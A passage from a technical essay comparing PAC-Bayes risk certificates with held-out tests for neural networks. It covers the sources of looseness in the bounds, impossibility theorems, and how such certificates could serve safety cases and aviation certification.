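The reply is much stronger when the team chooses among few candidates. Majumdar and colleagues' obstacle-avoidance experiment had only 50 policies, so the KL divergence could not exceed 3.9 nats. With 1,000 training environments and 99% confidence, that certificate is equivalent, by the formula above, to a held-out test in about 360 to 530 environments. A team that would have held out fewer than a third of its environments gets a tighter limit from PAC-Bayes and can train on all of them.

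### Choosing among networks after seeing the results

A PAC-Bayes bound covers whichever posterior the team picks, but the plain held-out bound covers only one network that the team chose before the test. If a team tests many networks and deploys the one with the fewest errors, that network's test error is probably slightly lower than its true error rate.

Correcting for this raises the limit only slightly. If the team lists 1,000 networks before the test, it replaces $\delta$ by $\delta/1000$, and the limit in the example rises from 3.3% to 3.7%. Repeated testing is harder to correct for, because a team that changes the network after seeing each result has no list in advance. It can still count the possible outcomes if it restricts what it learns from each test, as Labiad and colleagues did in training. Twenty yes-or-no answers can lead to about a million different networks, which raises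 the limit to about 4.0%. A team that looks freely at individual mistakes needs fresh data for the final test.

PAC-Bayes also accounts for selection, through the KL divergence, which is 5,000 nats in the worked example. The corresponding term for selecting among 1,000 candidates with a held-out test is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The reply is correct that PAC-Bayes has an advantage over careless use of test data, but a careful held-out test gives the same protection with a much smaller correction.

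### What the bound reveals about training

A held-out bound depends only on the number of errors and the size of the test. Lamb and colleagues object that such a bound does not help explain why a judge generalises, because it is the same for an update described in a thousand bits as for one described in a million if both make the same number of errors. PAC-Bayes certificates, by contrast, improve as the description gets shorter.

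That pattern is partly built in, because the description length is a term in the formula. Test errors, which measure performance on new data, are mostly higher for shorter updates. Ordinary LoRA has the longest updates and vacuous certificates, but it has the lowest test error for every judge on every benchmark in the study. Shorter updates may well have a smaller gap between training and test error, but users experience only the error rate.

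The researchers also used the certificate to choose among nine versions of the smaller Llama Guard's update, and compared this with choosing by error on a 10% validation split. Averaged over the four benchmarks, test error was 21.7% for the versions with the best certificates and 20.9% for those with the lowest validation error. The difference was larger on Egida, where the test errors were 20.4% and 16.8%. The certificate was a reasonable guide to which update to deploy, but a worse one than a small validation set.

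A team can minimise the complexity term during training, but training on the held-out errors would destroy the independence that makes the test valid.

### Where the looseness comes from

The KL divergence accounts for most of the gap when the prior is data-free. In Dziugaite and Roy's best result, the upper bound on the empirical risk was 2.8% and the divergence was 5,144 nats. If the divergence were zero and everything else stayed the same, the certificate would be 3.3% instead of 16.1%.

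Another part never shows up when one compares a certificate with the test error of the same predictor. To get a small divergence, the team adds noise or compresses the network, and both make the network worse. The fair comparison starts from the network that the team would have deployed otherwise. For the largest Qwen judge, the figures divide as follows:

| | Egida | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Test error with ordinary LoRA | 9.7% | 14.1% |
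| Added by the compact update | 6.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Added by the bound | 20.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Certificate | 36.0% | 16.9% |

The bound itself causes most of the loss when there are few labels, but with many labels most of the remaining loss comes from the judge, and a tighter inequality could recover almost none of it. Similarly, in the document-level certificate for GPT-2, compression added far more to the loss than the bound did.

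The inequality matters mainly for small samples. Foong and colleagues prove that no bound from the standard PAC-Bayes proof can be tighter, on average over samples, than the Seeger–Langford bound without its $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term, though nobody has proved that this shorter formula is a valid bound. The term hardly matters with 60,000 pictures, but with 30 examples, an empirical risk of 2%, a divergence of 1 nat and 90% confidence, dropping it would lower the certificate from 23.2% to 16.1%.

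Even this idealised formula cannot match the best held-out bound. Before any learning moves the posterior away from the prior, the divergence is zero and the formula becomes the held-out bound based on the binary KL divergence, which is looser than the exact binomial bound. For one error in 30 examples, at 90% confidence, the KL bound is 15.3% and the binomial bound is 12.4%. Foong and colleagues conclude that closing this gap will take a new method of proof.

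### The dispute over learned priors

Learned priors remove most of the KL divergence and produced the tightest image certificates in the table. García-Pérez and colleagues object that such a certificate is really an ordinary test. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) examined this objection in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* A team could stop after training the prior's centre on the first part of the data and use the second part as a test set. In 13 of the 14 published cases they checked, this test gave a tighter bound than the PAC-Bayes certificate.

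The CIFAR-10 result in the table shows how this happens. Training the prior left 15,000 images unused. A network with an error rate of 14.8% on those images would get a held-out bound of 15.3% at the same confidence, compared with a certificate of 16.7%. The posterior can use all the data but gains little from it. The prior has to be narrow so that networks sampled from it are accurate, and moving the posterior away from a narrow prior sharply increases the KL term in the bound. The posterior therefore stays very close to the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues call the whole procedure "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

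Learned priors also explain an odd result in the experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, where larger networks did not have larger KL divergences. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest that a larger network, once trained on the first part of the data, already makes few errors on the second part. Moving the posterior away from the prior would then improve it little. On this account, the small divergence results from good generalisation and cannot be the reason for it.

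The certificates are still valid, and a learned prior is worth having if the second part of the data substantially improves the network, as it might when examples are scarce. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* argues for learned priors but, as Foong and colleagues report, also states that a test set would give tighter bounds.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Several theorems limit what PAC-Bayes and related bounds can do, but none of them affects a held-out test. Some restrict which networks a team can certify, and others only weaken the claim that the bounds explain why networks generalise.

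**How good the prior must already be.** Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best certificate any posterior can achieve depends only on how the empirical risk is distributed under the prior. This is the distribution of errors one gets by drawing networks from the prior and testing each on the sample. The architecture and the structure of the data affect the best certificate only through this distribution.

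The certificate depends less on the prior's average risk than on the risk of its best classifiers. Suppose there are 500 examples and the prior gives equal weight to a perfect classifier and one that errs half the time. The prior's average risk is 25%, but the posterior can reach a certificate of 6.2%. A prior that puts all its weight on one classifier with a 10% error rate has a lower average risk, but its certificate is no better than 15.5%.

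They turn this into a requirement for a simplified version of Catoni's bound. To certify a risk of $G$, the prior must give networks with an empirical risk of at most $G/(1-\alpha)$ a total probability of at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{\delta}\,e^{-2G^2n}$$

for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For 60,000 examples, a target of 1.5% and 96.5% confidence, this means a probability of about $5\times10^{-12}$ for networks that err on less than 1.65% of the sample. That sounds like almost nothing, but guessing the digits at random would do so well with a probability below $10^{-50{,}000}$. Even a prior that had already sorted the MNIST pictures into 20 perfect groups, and only had to guess each group's label, would reach just $1.9\times10^{-20}$.

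These numbers overstate the difficulty because the simplified bound ignores the low variance of rare errors. Under the Seeger–Langford bound, a certificate of 1.5% requires the prior to assign a probability of only about $10^{-21}$ to networks with an empirical risk of 1%. For networks that make no errors on the sample, $10^{-390}$ is enough. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound would relax the requirement but don't calculate by how much.

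The general theorem still holds after this correction, and it mainly limits what a certificate can explain. A certificate can be better on real labels than on random ones only if the prior already favours networks that fit the real labels. The bound then confirms that the prior was good but doesn't explain why. The theorem also limits certification with data-free priors. In very wide and deep fully connected networks with the usual Gaussian weights, the output hardly depends on the input, so such a prior gives good networks almost no probability. Picard-Weibel and colleagues treat Lotfi and colleagues' code-length prior as a partial exception, but they attribute its success to the idea of compression rather than to PAC-Bayes.

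In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks on increasing amounts of MNIST data, each until it classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while two well-known norm-based bounds, including Neyshabur and colleagues' bound with the product of spectral norms, rose by a factor of nearly 5. The effect was strongest when the network updated its weights after every image, and larger batches reduced it.

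They then constructed examples in which such bounds must fail. In the simplest one, each input has a short part that determines the label and a very long part that is noise. The classifier learns the noise vectors of the training examples along with the real signal. On new inputs the stored noise has almost no effect, so the classifier's error rate is at most a small $\epsilon$. But if the noise in every training example is reversed, the classifier gets all of these mirror examples wrong, although the mirror sample was exactly as likely as the original.

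A short calculation shows what this does to PAC-Bayes. The theorem holds for all posteriors at once, so for nearly every mirror sample it also holds for the posterior $Q$ trained on the original sample. Suppose $Q$ errs on every mirror example, as the trained classifier does. Its empirical risk there is 1 and its true risk at most $\epsilon$, so

$$\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} \le \mathrm{kl}(1\,\|\,R(Q)) \le B$$

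The term $B$ is the same for both samples because the KL divergence depends only on $Q$ and the prior. On the original sample the empirical risk is zero, so the certificate is $1-e^{-B}$, which is at least $1-\epsilon$. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% therefore gets a certified error bound of at least 99%. Nagarajan and Kolter reach the same conclusion for PAC-Bayes bounds in their settings.

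This result limits certification, but only when the team certifies a network of this kind on the same examples that the network memorised. It does not apply if the posterior contains enough noise to wipe out the irregularities, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that their results leave room for training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Non-vacuous certificates for noisy and compressed networks show that certification can avoid this limit on real tasks. The result is a much broader objection to using these bounds to explain why ordinary training works, because ordinary training adds no such noise.

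A few examples are enough to learn a good threshold for a classifier that labels every point on a line above that threshold as positive. However, Livni and Moran (2020) prove in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that for any algorithm that learns this task, there is some distribution of perfectly separable data for which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large.

If the line is cut into a million intervals, a prior fixed in advance must give at least one of them a probability of a millionth or less. If all the data lie in that interval, a good posterior has a divergence of about 13.8 nats from the prior, and finer cuts increase this without limit. Computers have finite precision, however, and a threshold stored in 32 bits needs at most 22.2 nats, which with 1,000 examples and no errors still gives a certificate of about 3%. The theorem therefore rules out PAC-Bayes as a complete theory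 of what is learnable, but it hardly restricts the certification of actual networks.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) proves that no bound computed from the training data and the trained network alone can be close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. The result applies to networks large enough to fit almost any labels. Roughly, an algorithm that found the rule behind the labels and one that memorised them can produce the same network from the same training set. The bound is the same in both cases, so it must be too high in the first or too low in the second.

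Letting the formula depend on the algorithm helps only partly. If the algorithm is accurate on certain distributions, no bound for it can be tight on all of them. This limits certification from training data only for someone who wants one formula that works everywhere. A bound can still be tight on a team's own task if the prior suits that task, and if it doesn't, the certificate is loose but still valid. A held-out test avoids this limit because it measures how the network behaves on examples it has never fitted, which is information the training set doesn't contain.

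## Using the certificate in a safety argument

A safety case is a document in which engineers argue that a system is safe for one application in a defined operating environment. They start from a top claim, such as "this network is safe enough for this use", and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) sets out such an argument for deep networks, with separate claims for reliability, robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. A risk certificate is evidence for the reliability claim, so a low certified error rate does not by itself show that a system is safe to use.

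### From risk to probability of failure on demand

Some safety systems act only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. The international standard IEC 61508 measures their reliability by the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a single demand. Zhao and colleagues point out that the pfd of a classifier is its risk under 0–1 loss if the data distribution matches the operational profile, which is how often each input occurs in use. A certificate of 3% is then an upper limit of 3% on the pfd.

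Systems that run continuously, such as flight control software, need a failure rate per hour instead. A neural network that reads ten camera frames a second processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a pfd of 1 in 10,000 per frame allows an average of 3.6 misread frames an hour. Whether a misread frame causes harm depends on the rest of the system.

The required pfd also depends on the rest of the system. Many critical systems have a backup channel and fail only if both channels fail. If each channel has a pfd of 1% and the failures are independent, the pair's pfd is 0.01%. But a hard input, such as a pedestrian in fog, may make both channels fail. If they always fail together, the pair's pfd is still 1%. Zhao and colleagues call dividing a requirement between channels an open problem. A team that has both channels can avoid this problem by certifying the pair as one predictor, with a loss of 1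 only when both err.

### Why delta is not the assessor's confidence

A safety case needs a statement such as "we are 95% confident that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 10,000". This expresses a degree of belief about one network, whereas the $1-\delta$ in a PAC-Bayes bound describes how often the procedure gives a correct limit.

The confidence level can differ greatly from the share of networks with a clean test that meet the limit. Suppose a company tests each of its networks on 30,000 fresh examples. A network that makes no errors gets an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on its probability of failure on demand (pfd), at 95% confidence. Suppose 1% of the company's networks never err and the other 99% have a pfd just above 1 in 10,000. All of the first group and 5% of the second make no errors on the test, so only 17% of the networks with a clean test meet the limit. The 95%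 is still correct for the procedure, because the remaining networks make at least one error and get a higher limit, which they do meet. If 90% of the company's networks never erred, over 99% of those with a clean test would meet the limit.

The assessor's confidence therefore depends on what was plausible before the test. An ordinary Bayesian analysis represents this with a complete prior distribution over the pfd (a different object from the PAC-Bayes prior over networks), but nobody can justify every detail of it. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements about the prior, and the assessor then uses the worst prior consistent with them.

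### Updating the confidence with failure-free operation

In the framework of Zhao and colleagues, the partial prior knowledge comes from development evidence and is typically a statement that the pfd is at most $\epsilon$ with probability $\theta$. In their example, the input is a single number, with all values equally likely, and a verifier has proved that the network's label stays constant in a neighbourhood of each known example. If these neighbourhoods cover all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the input range, and the network's label is correct throughout them, the pfd is at most $\epsilon$. The assessor may doubt that the verifier is free of bugs or that the true label is constant in each neighbourhood, and $1-\theta$ measures that doubt.

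Zhao and colleagues also name generalisation bounds as a source of prior knowledge. A PAC-Bayes certificate could supply $\epsilon$, but the assessor would still have to choose $\theta$ by judgement, based on the data, the code and the track record of similar networks.

Failure-free operation then raises the confidence. Let $p$ be the required pfd, with $\epsilon < p$. The worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, because these positions make the evidence favour the claim as little as possible. After $n$ independent demands without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

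$$\Pr(\text{pfd} \le p) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

If the probability of failure on demand (pfd) must be at most 1 in 10,000, an assessor who is 90% sure that it is at most 1 in 100,000 needs about 8,300 failure-free demands to become 95% confident that the system meets the requirement. An assessor who starts only 50% sure of this lower pfd needs about 32,700. The demands must be separate from the data used to produce the certificate, or the same evidence counts twice.

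This calculation also shows that a certificate is no help if $\epsilon$ is larger than $p$. The worst prior can then put all its probability just above $p$, so the confidence is zero however long the system runs without failing. The safety judge's certificate of 16.9% therefore contributes nothing to a claim of 1 in 10,000.

A single failure also reduces the confidence to zero, because the worst prior can then put the probability $\theta$ on a pfd of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the same result for predictions of future operation. They argue that it reflects how little the assessor has justified, rather than excessive caution. To avoid it, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect, which means stating probabilities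 for at least three ranges of the pfd.

They also calculate how many more tests this caution requires. The claim in their example is a 99% probability that the software handles its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior over the pfd, the claim requires 4,602 failure-free demands. With the worst prior that matches the uniform one on only three ranges, it requires 46,861. The difference of some 42,000 tests is due to the uniform prior's shape inside those ranges, and no evidence supports that shape.

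### Sample sizes for rare failures

A team can also try to reach the required pfd with a certificate alone. The table shows how many examples this takes at 95% confidence if the network makes no errors on them.

| Required pfd | Held-out test | PAC-Bayes, KL of 63 nats | PAC-Bayes, KL of 5,000 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7,100 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 730,000 | 50 million |
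| 1 in a million | 3 million | 76 million | 5 billion |

The number of examples needed for a held-out test is about $\ln(20)$, or 3.0, divided by the required pfd. For a PAC-Bayes bound, the KL divergence plus the logarithmic terms replaces $\ln(20)$. With a required pfd of 1 in 10,000 and a divergence of 63 nats, the sum is 73.4. This divergence comes from the 80-bit update of a safety judge, so even one of the shortest descriptions in the literature requires 24 times as many examples as a held-out test.

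The target of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for some uses. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example threshold, per item, for robots that handle objects. The harder condition to meet is that the predictor makes no errors on the held-out examples. One error raises the number of examples required from 30,000 to 47,000. Even the predictor behind the 1.6% certificate on MNIST errs on about one picture in a hundred, and at that rate more data cannot bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000.

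For aircraft, He and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft. Salako and Muhammad accept that demonstrating such high reliability is often infeasible. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior.

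### When operating conditions change

The certificate applies to the distribution that produced the sample. If the new distribution is not too different, a penalty can cover the change. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. An error by a fixed network is one such event, so

$$R_{\text{new}}(h) \le R_{\text{old}}(h) + \mathrm{TV}(D_{\text{new}}, D_{\text{old}})$$

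A similar limit uses the KL divergence between the two distributions of labelled examples:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_{\text{new}}(h)\,\|\,R_{\text{old}}(h)\big) \le \mathrm{KL}(D_{\text{new}}\|D_{\text{old}})$$

The penalty hardly matters for a loose certificate, since a distance of 1% raises a limit of 15.4% to 16.4%. But for rare failures, the same distance raises a limit of 1 in 10,000 to 1.01%, about a hundred times higher, because all the probability that moved might have landed on inputs the network gets wrong. With the second formula, a divergence of only 0.01 nats raises the 1 in 10,000 limit to 0.38%.

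The team also has to know the distance, which is very hard to measure for images or text. He et al. meet the same problem when they split a robot's risk into four parts: the failure rate in simulated tests, the sampling error, the gap between the simulated and real robot, and the gap between the simulated and real environment. A PAC-Bayes bound addresses only the first two. For the last, they suggest estimating how much more likely each scenario is in reality than in simulation, but acknowledge that this is hard when scenarios have many variables.

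Often only the mix of conditions changes, and then it is more practical to combine separate guarantees for each condition. *CUBICS* (2026) uses separate probabilistic guarantees for different situations instead of one global failure rate. With PAC-Bayes, a team could compute one certificate per condition. Suppose the certificates limit the failure rate to 1% by day, 5% at night and 8% in rain. For a fleet that drives 80% by day, 15% at night and 5% in rain, the overall limit is 1.95%. If the mix changes to 50%, 30% and 20%, the limit becomes 3.6%, which the team can calculate without new data. However, each certificate would be based on a smaller sample, and a new condition such as snow would still need its own certificate.

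If neither repair works, the team has to collect new data and compute a new certificate.

### Dependent data and wrong labels

Suppose 30,000 error-free frames come from 300 videos. Frames from the same video are not independent, so the safe choice is to count each video as one sample, just as the work on robots counts each environment as one. This raises the upper limit on the error rate from 0.01% to 1%.

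Operational data have the same problem, because a system that fails once may well fail again on the next, similar demand. Salako and Muhammad describe work from 2023 and 2024 in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conclusions of conservative Bayesian inference. Zhao and colleagues had earlier reported a belief that dependence between demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare, and asked for further study, but the later evidence goes against that belief.

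Wrong labels limit how low a pfd a team can claim. When a network errs, either its output differs from the recorded label or the label is wrong. If a share $\eta$ of labels is wrong, the true risk is therefore at most $\eta$ plus the risk measured against the recorded labels. With 1% of labels wrong, a team cannot use this bound to support a limit below 1%, however much data it has.

Experts can estimate $\eta$ by rechecking a random sample of labels. To show that it is at most 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence, they would have to recheck about 60,000 labels and find no mistakes. Rechecking only the examples where the network and the label disagree can miss errors, because a network trained on flawed labels can learn the labellers' mistakes and give the same wrong answers. Some inputs also have no single right label, because competent people disagree about them. Zhao and colleagues count this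 as irreducible error, which better training cannot remove.

### Attackers and errors of unequal severity

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is calculated on the assumption that inputs arrive according to the operational profile. An attacker instead searches for an input on which the network fails and can then reuse it.

The solution is to certify the adversarial risk instead. He and colleagues propose something similar for whole robots. They separate conditions that do not react to the robot, such as the weather, from those that do, such as people who try to defeat its safety measures. They model the first kind with a probability distribution. For the second, they assume the worst behaviour within limits set by law and knowledge of the domain. The certificate then depends on those limits and does not cover an attacker who exceeds them.

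The 0–1 loss also treats all mistakes alike, although a missed pedestrian is far worse than a false alarm. If the team can fix the cost of each kind of mistake in advance, it can scale the costs to lie between 0 and 1 and use the ordinary bound. Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj (2024), in *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, avoid having to fix the costs. Let $r_j$ be the average rate of outcome $j$ on the sample and $R_j$ its true rate, for networks drawn from the posterior. Their bound limits all the rates together:

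$$\sum_j r_j \ln\frac{r_j}{R_j} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{\xi}{\delta}}{n}$$

where $\xi$ depends on the sample size and the number of possible outcomes. For two outcomes, right and wrong, this is essentially the Seeger–Langford bound.

For example, a network might miss a pedestrian in 0.1% of 60,000 pictures and raise a false alarm in 2.9%. With a KL divergence of 63 nats and $\delta = 0.05$, the ordinary certificate limits the total error to 3.9% but doesn't rule out that all of these errors are missed pedestrians. With three outcomes, $\ln\xi$ is about 11, and the joint bound limits missed pedestrians to 0.36%. The joint bound holds for any weighting of the two mistakes, even one the team chooses after seeing the results.

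The penalty for this flexibility grows with the number of kinds of mistake. A ten-class problem has 90 kinds, which raises $\ln\xi$ to roughly 340 nats. Ninety separate certificates would each need only an extra $\ln 90$, or 4.5 nats, so they are the better choice if the team only wants a limit on each kind.

### Several certificates at once

A safety case usually relies on more than one certificate. The probability that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities (the union bound), so three certificates at 95% confidence are all correct with a probability of at least 85%. The team can keep 95% confidence in the whole set by computing each certificate with a third of $\delta$.

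This increases the required sample size by a small percentage for PAC-Bayes and a larger one for a held-out test. Suppose a company releases a new version every month for five years and wants all 60 certificates to be correct with 95% probability. Each certificate then needs an extra $\ln 60$, or 4.1 nats. For a pfd of 1 in 10,000 with no errors observed, the held-out test grows from 30,000 to 71,000 examples, while the PAC-Bayes sample with 63 nats grows from about 730,000 to 780,000.

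The risks also add up when any one component can cause a failure. If a detector fails on at most 1% of inputs and the classifier after it fails on at most 2%, the pair fails on at most 3%, even if the failures are correlated. But the data for the classifier's certificate must come from the detector's real output, including its badly cropped images.

### The dispute over probabilistic guarantees

Engineers disagree about whether an error probability is an acceptable basis for a safety claim. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a probabilistic view with a binary view, in which engineers establish exactly where a system is safe and operate it only there. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues favour the probabilistic view. They concede that a limit on the error rate at a stated confidence is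 weaker than a proof that failures never happen, but they consider such a proof infeasible in practice because nobody can specify in advance everything a system will meet in an open environment.

Bensalem and colleagues are also less hopeful about the networks themselves than Zhao and colleagues were, although two researchers worked on both papers. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues were aiming for networks that might be perfect apart from the irreducible error. By 2023, Bensalem and colleagues thought failures were too easy to find for a perfect network to be likely. They propose adding a monitor that compares each input with recorded good and bad behaviour and warns when the network may be wrong. They want statistical guarantees for the monitor as well, because one that warned about every input would be safe but would make the network unusable.

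He and his colleagues go further, arguing that deterministic proof is the wrong target for robots and vehicles that work in many environments. They would instead prove that the remaining risk is below a threshold, then keep lowering the threshold. Their plan still uses deterministic proofs inside a verified region, with a statistical limit for everything outside it.

The case for proof comes from aircraft collision avoidance, where a table gives the right advice for each encounter between two aircraft. The table needs at least four gigabytes, which is too much for current avionics. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) therefore train small networks to reproduce it. They then check the networks on every entry and store each wrong answer in a second, much smaller table, which the system consults before it uses a network.

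| | Horizontal avoidance | Vertical avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and corrections | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the original table on every entry. Christensen and colleagues call this "a strictly stronger claim" than a probabilistic bound, which is true for those entries. The claim needs no $\delta$ or operational profile, and an attacker cannot find an entry that fails.

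However, the guarantee covers only the points on the grid. Real aircraft have positions and speeds between grid points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one without a proof that this is safe. The experiments also cover a reduced problem, in which the horizontal system fixes both aircraft at one speed. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states in each partition.

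More importantly, the method works because a complete table of right answers exists. Nobody has such a table for tasks like recognizing pedestrians in photographs, which Bensalem and colleagues have in mind. The two camps therefore disagree less than their language suggests. An exhaustive check is better than any PAC-Bayes bound when a team can write down the right answer for every input. Otherwise, the team has to get the error rate from data, and data cannot demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. A system that must meet that rate needs an architecture in which a network's mistake alone does not cause an accident.

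### What regulators ask for

In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) found no released standard specifically for certifying machine learning. IEC 61508 and its adaptation for cars, ISO 26262, address malfunctions of electronic systems. A newer automotive standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, but Tambon and colleagues found that it had no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

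The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has come closest to asking for a generalisation bound. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee that training on sampled data carries over to unseen operational data. Its 2024 guidance made this an objective, LM-04, which according to Christensen and colleagues requires quantifiable generalisation bounds. In the same guidance, EASA acknowledges that bounds from statistical learning theory are typically too loose for large networks. EASA's slides on a research project about approving machine learning applications list "quantifiable guarantees" as a goal and link the project to LM-04.

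A draft of the next version came out on June 3, 2026, and EASA (2026) took comments until August 12. Christensen and colleagues report that the draft splits LM-04 into one objective for bounds established beforehand and another for verification afterwards. They consider learning-theory bounds still too loose to meet the first objective for large networks, and they use their exhaustive check to meet the second. A held-out test seems a natural candidate for the second objective when an exhaustive check is impossible.

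None of this is binding law yet. In November 2025 the agency also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants how they verified that a model meets "generalisation and robustness properties". The paper doesn't prescribe a method or a number, so an applicant with a PAC-Bayes certificate would have to persuade the regulator that the limit is low enough and that the certificate's assumptions hold in flight.
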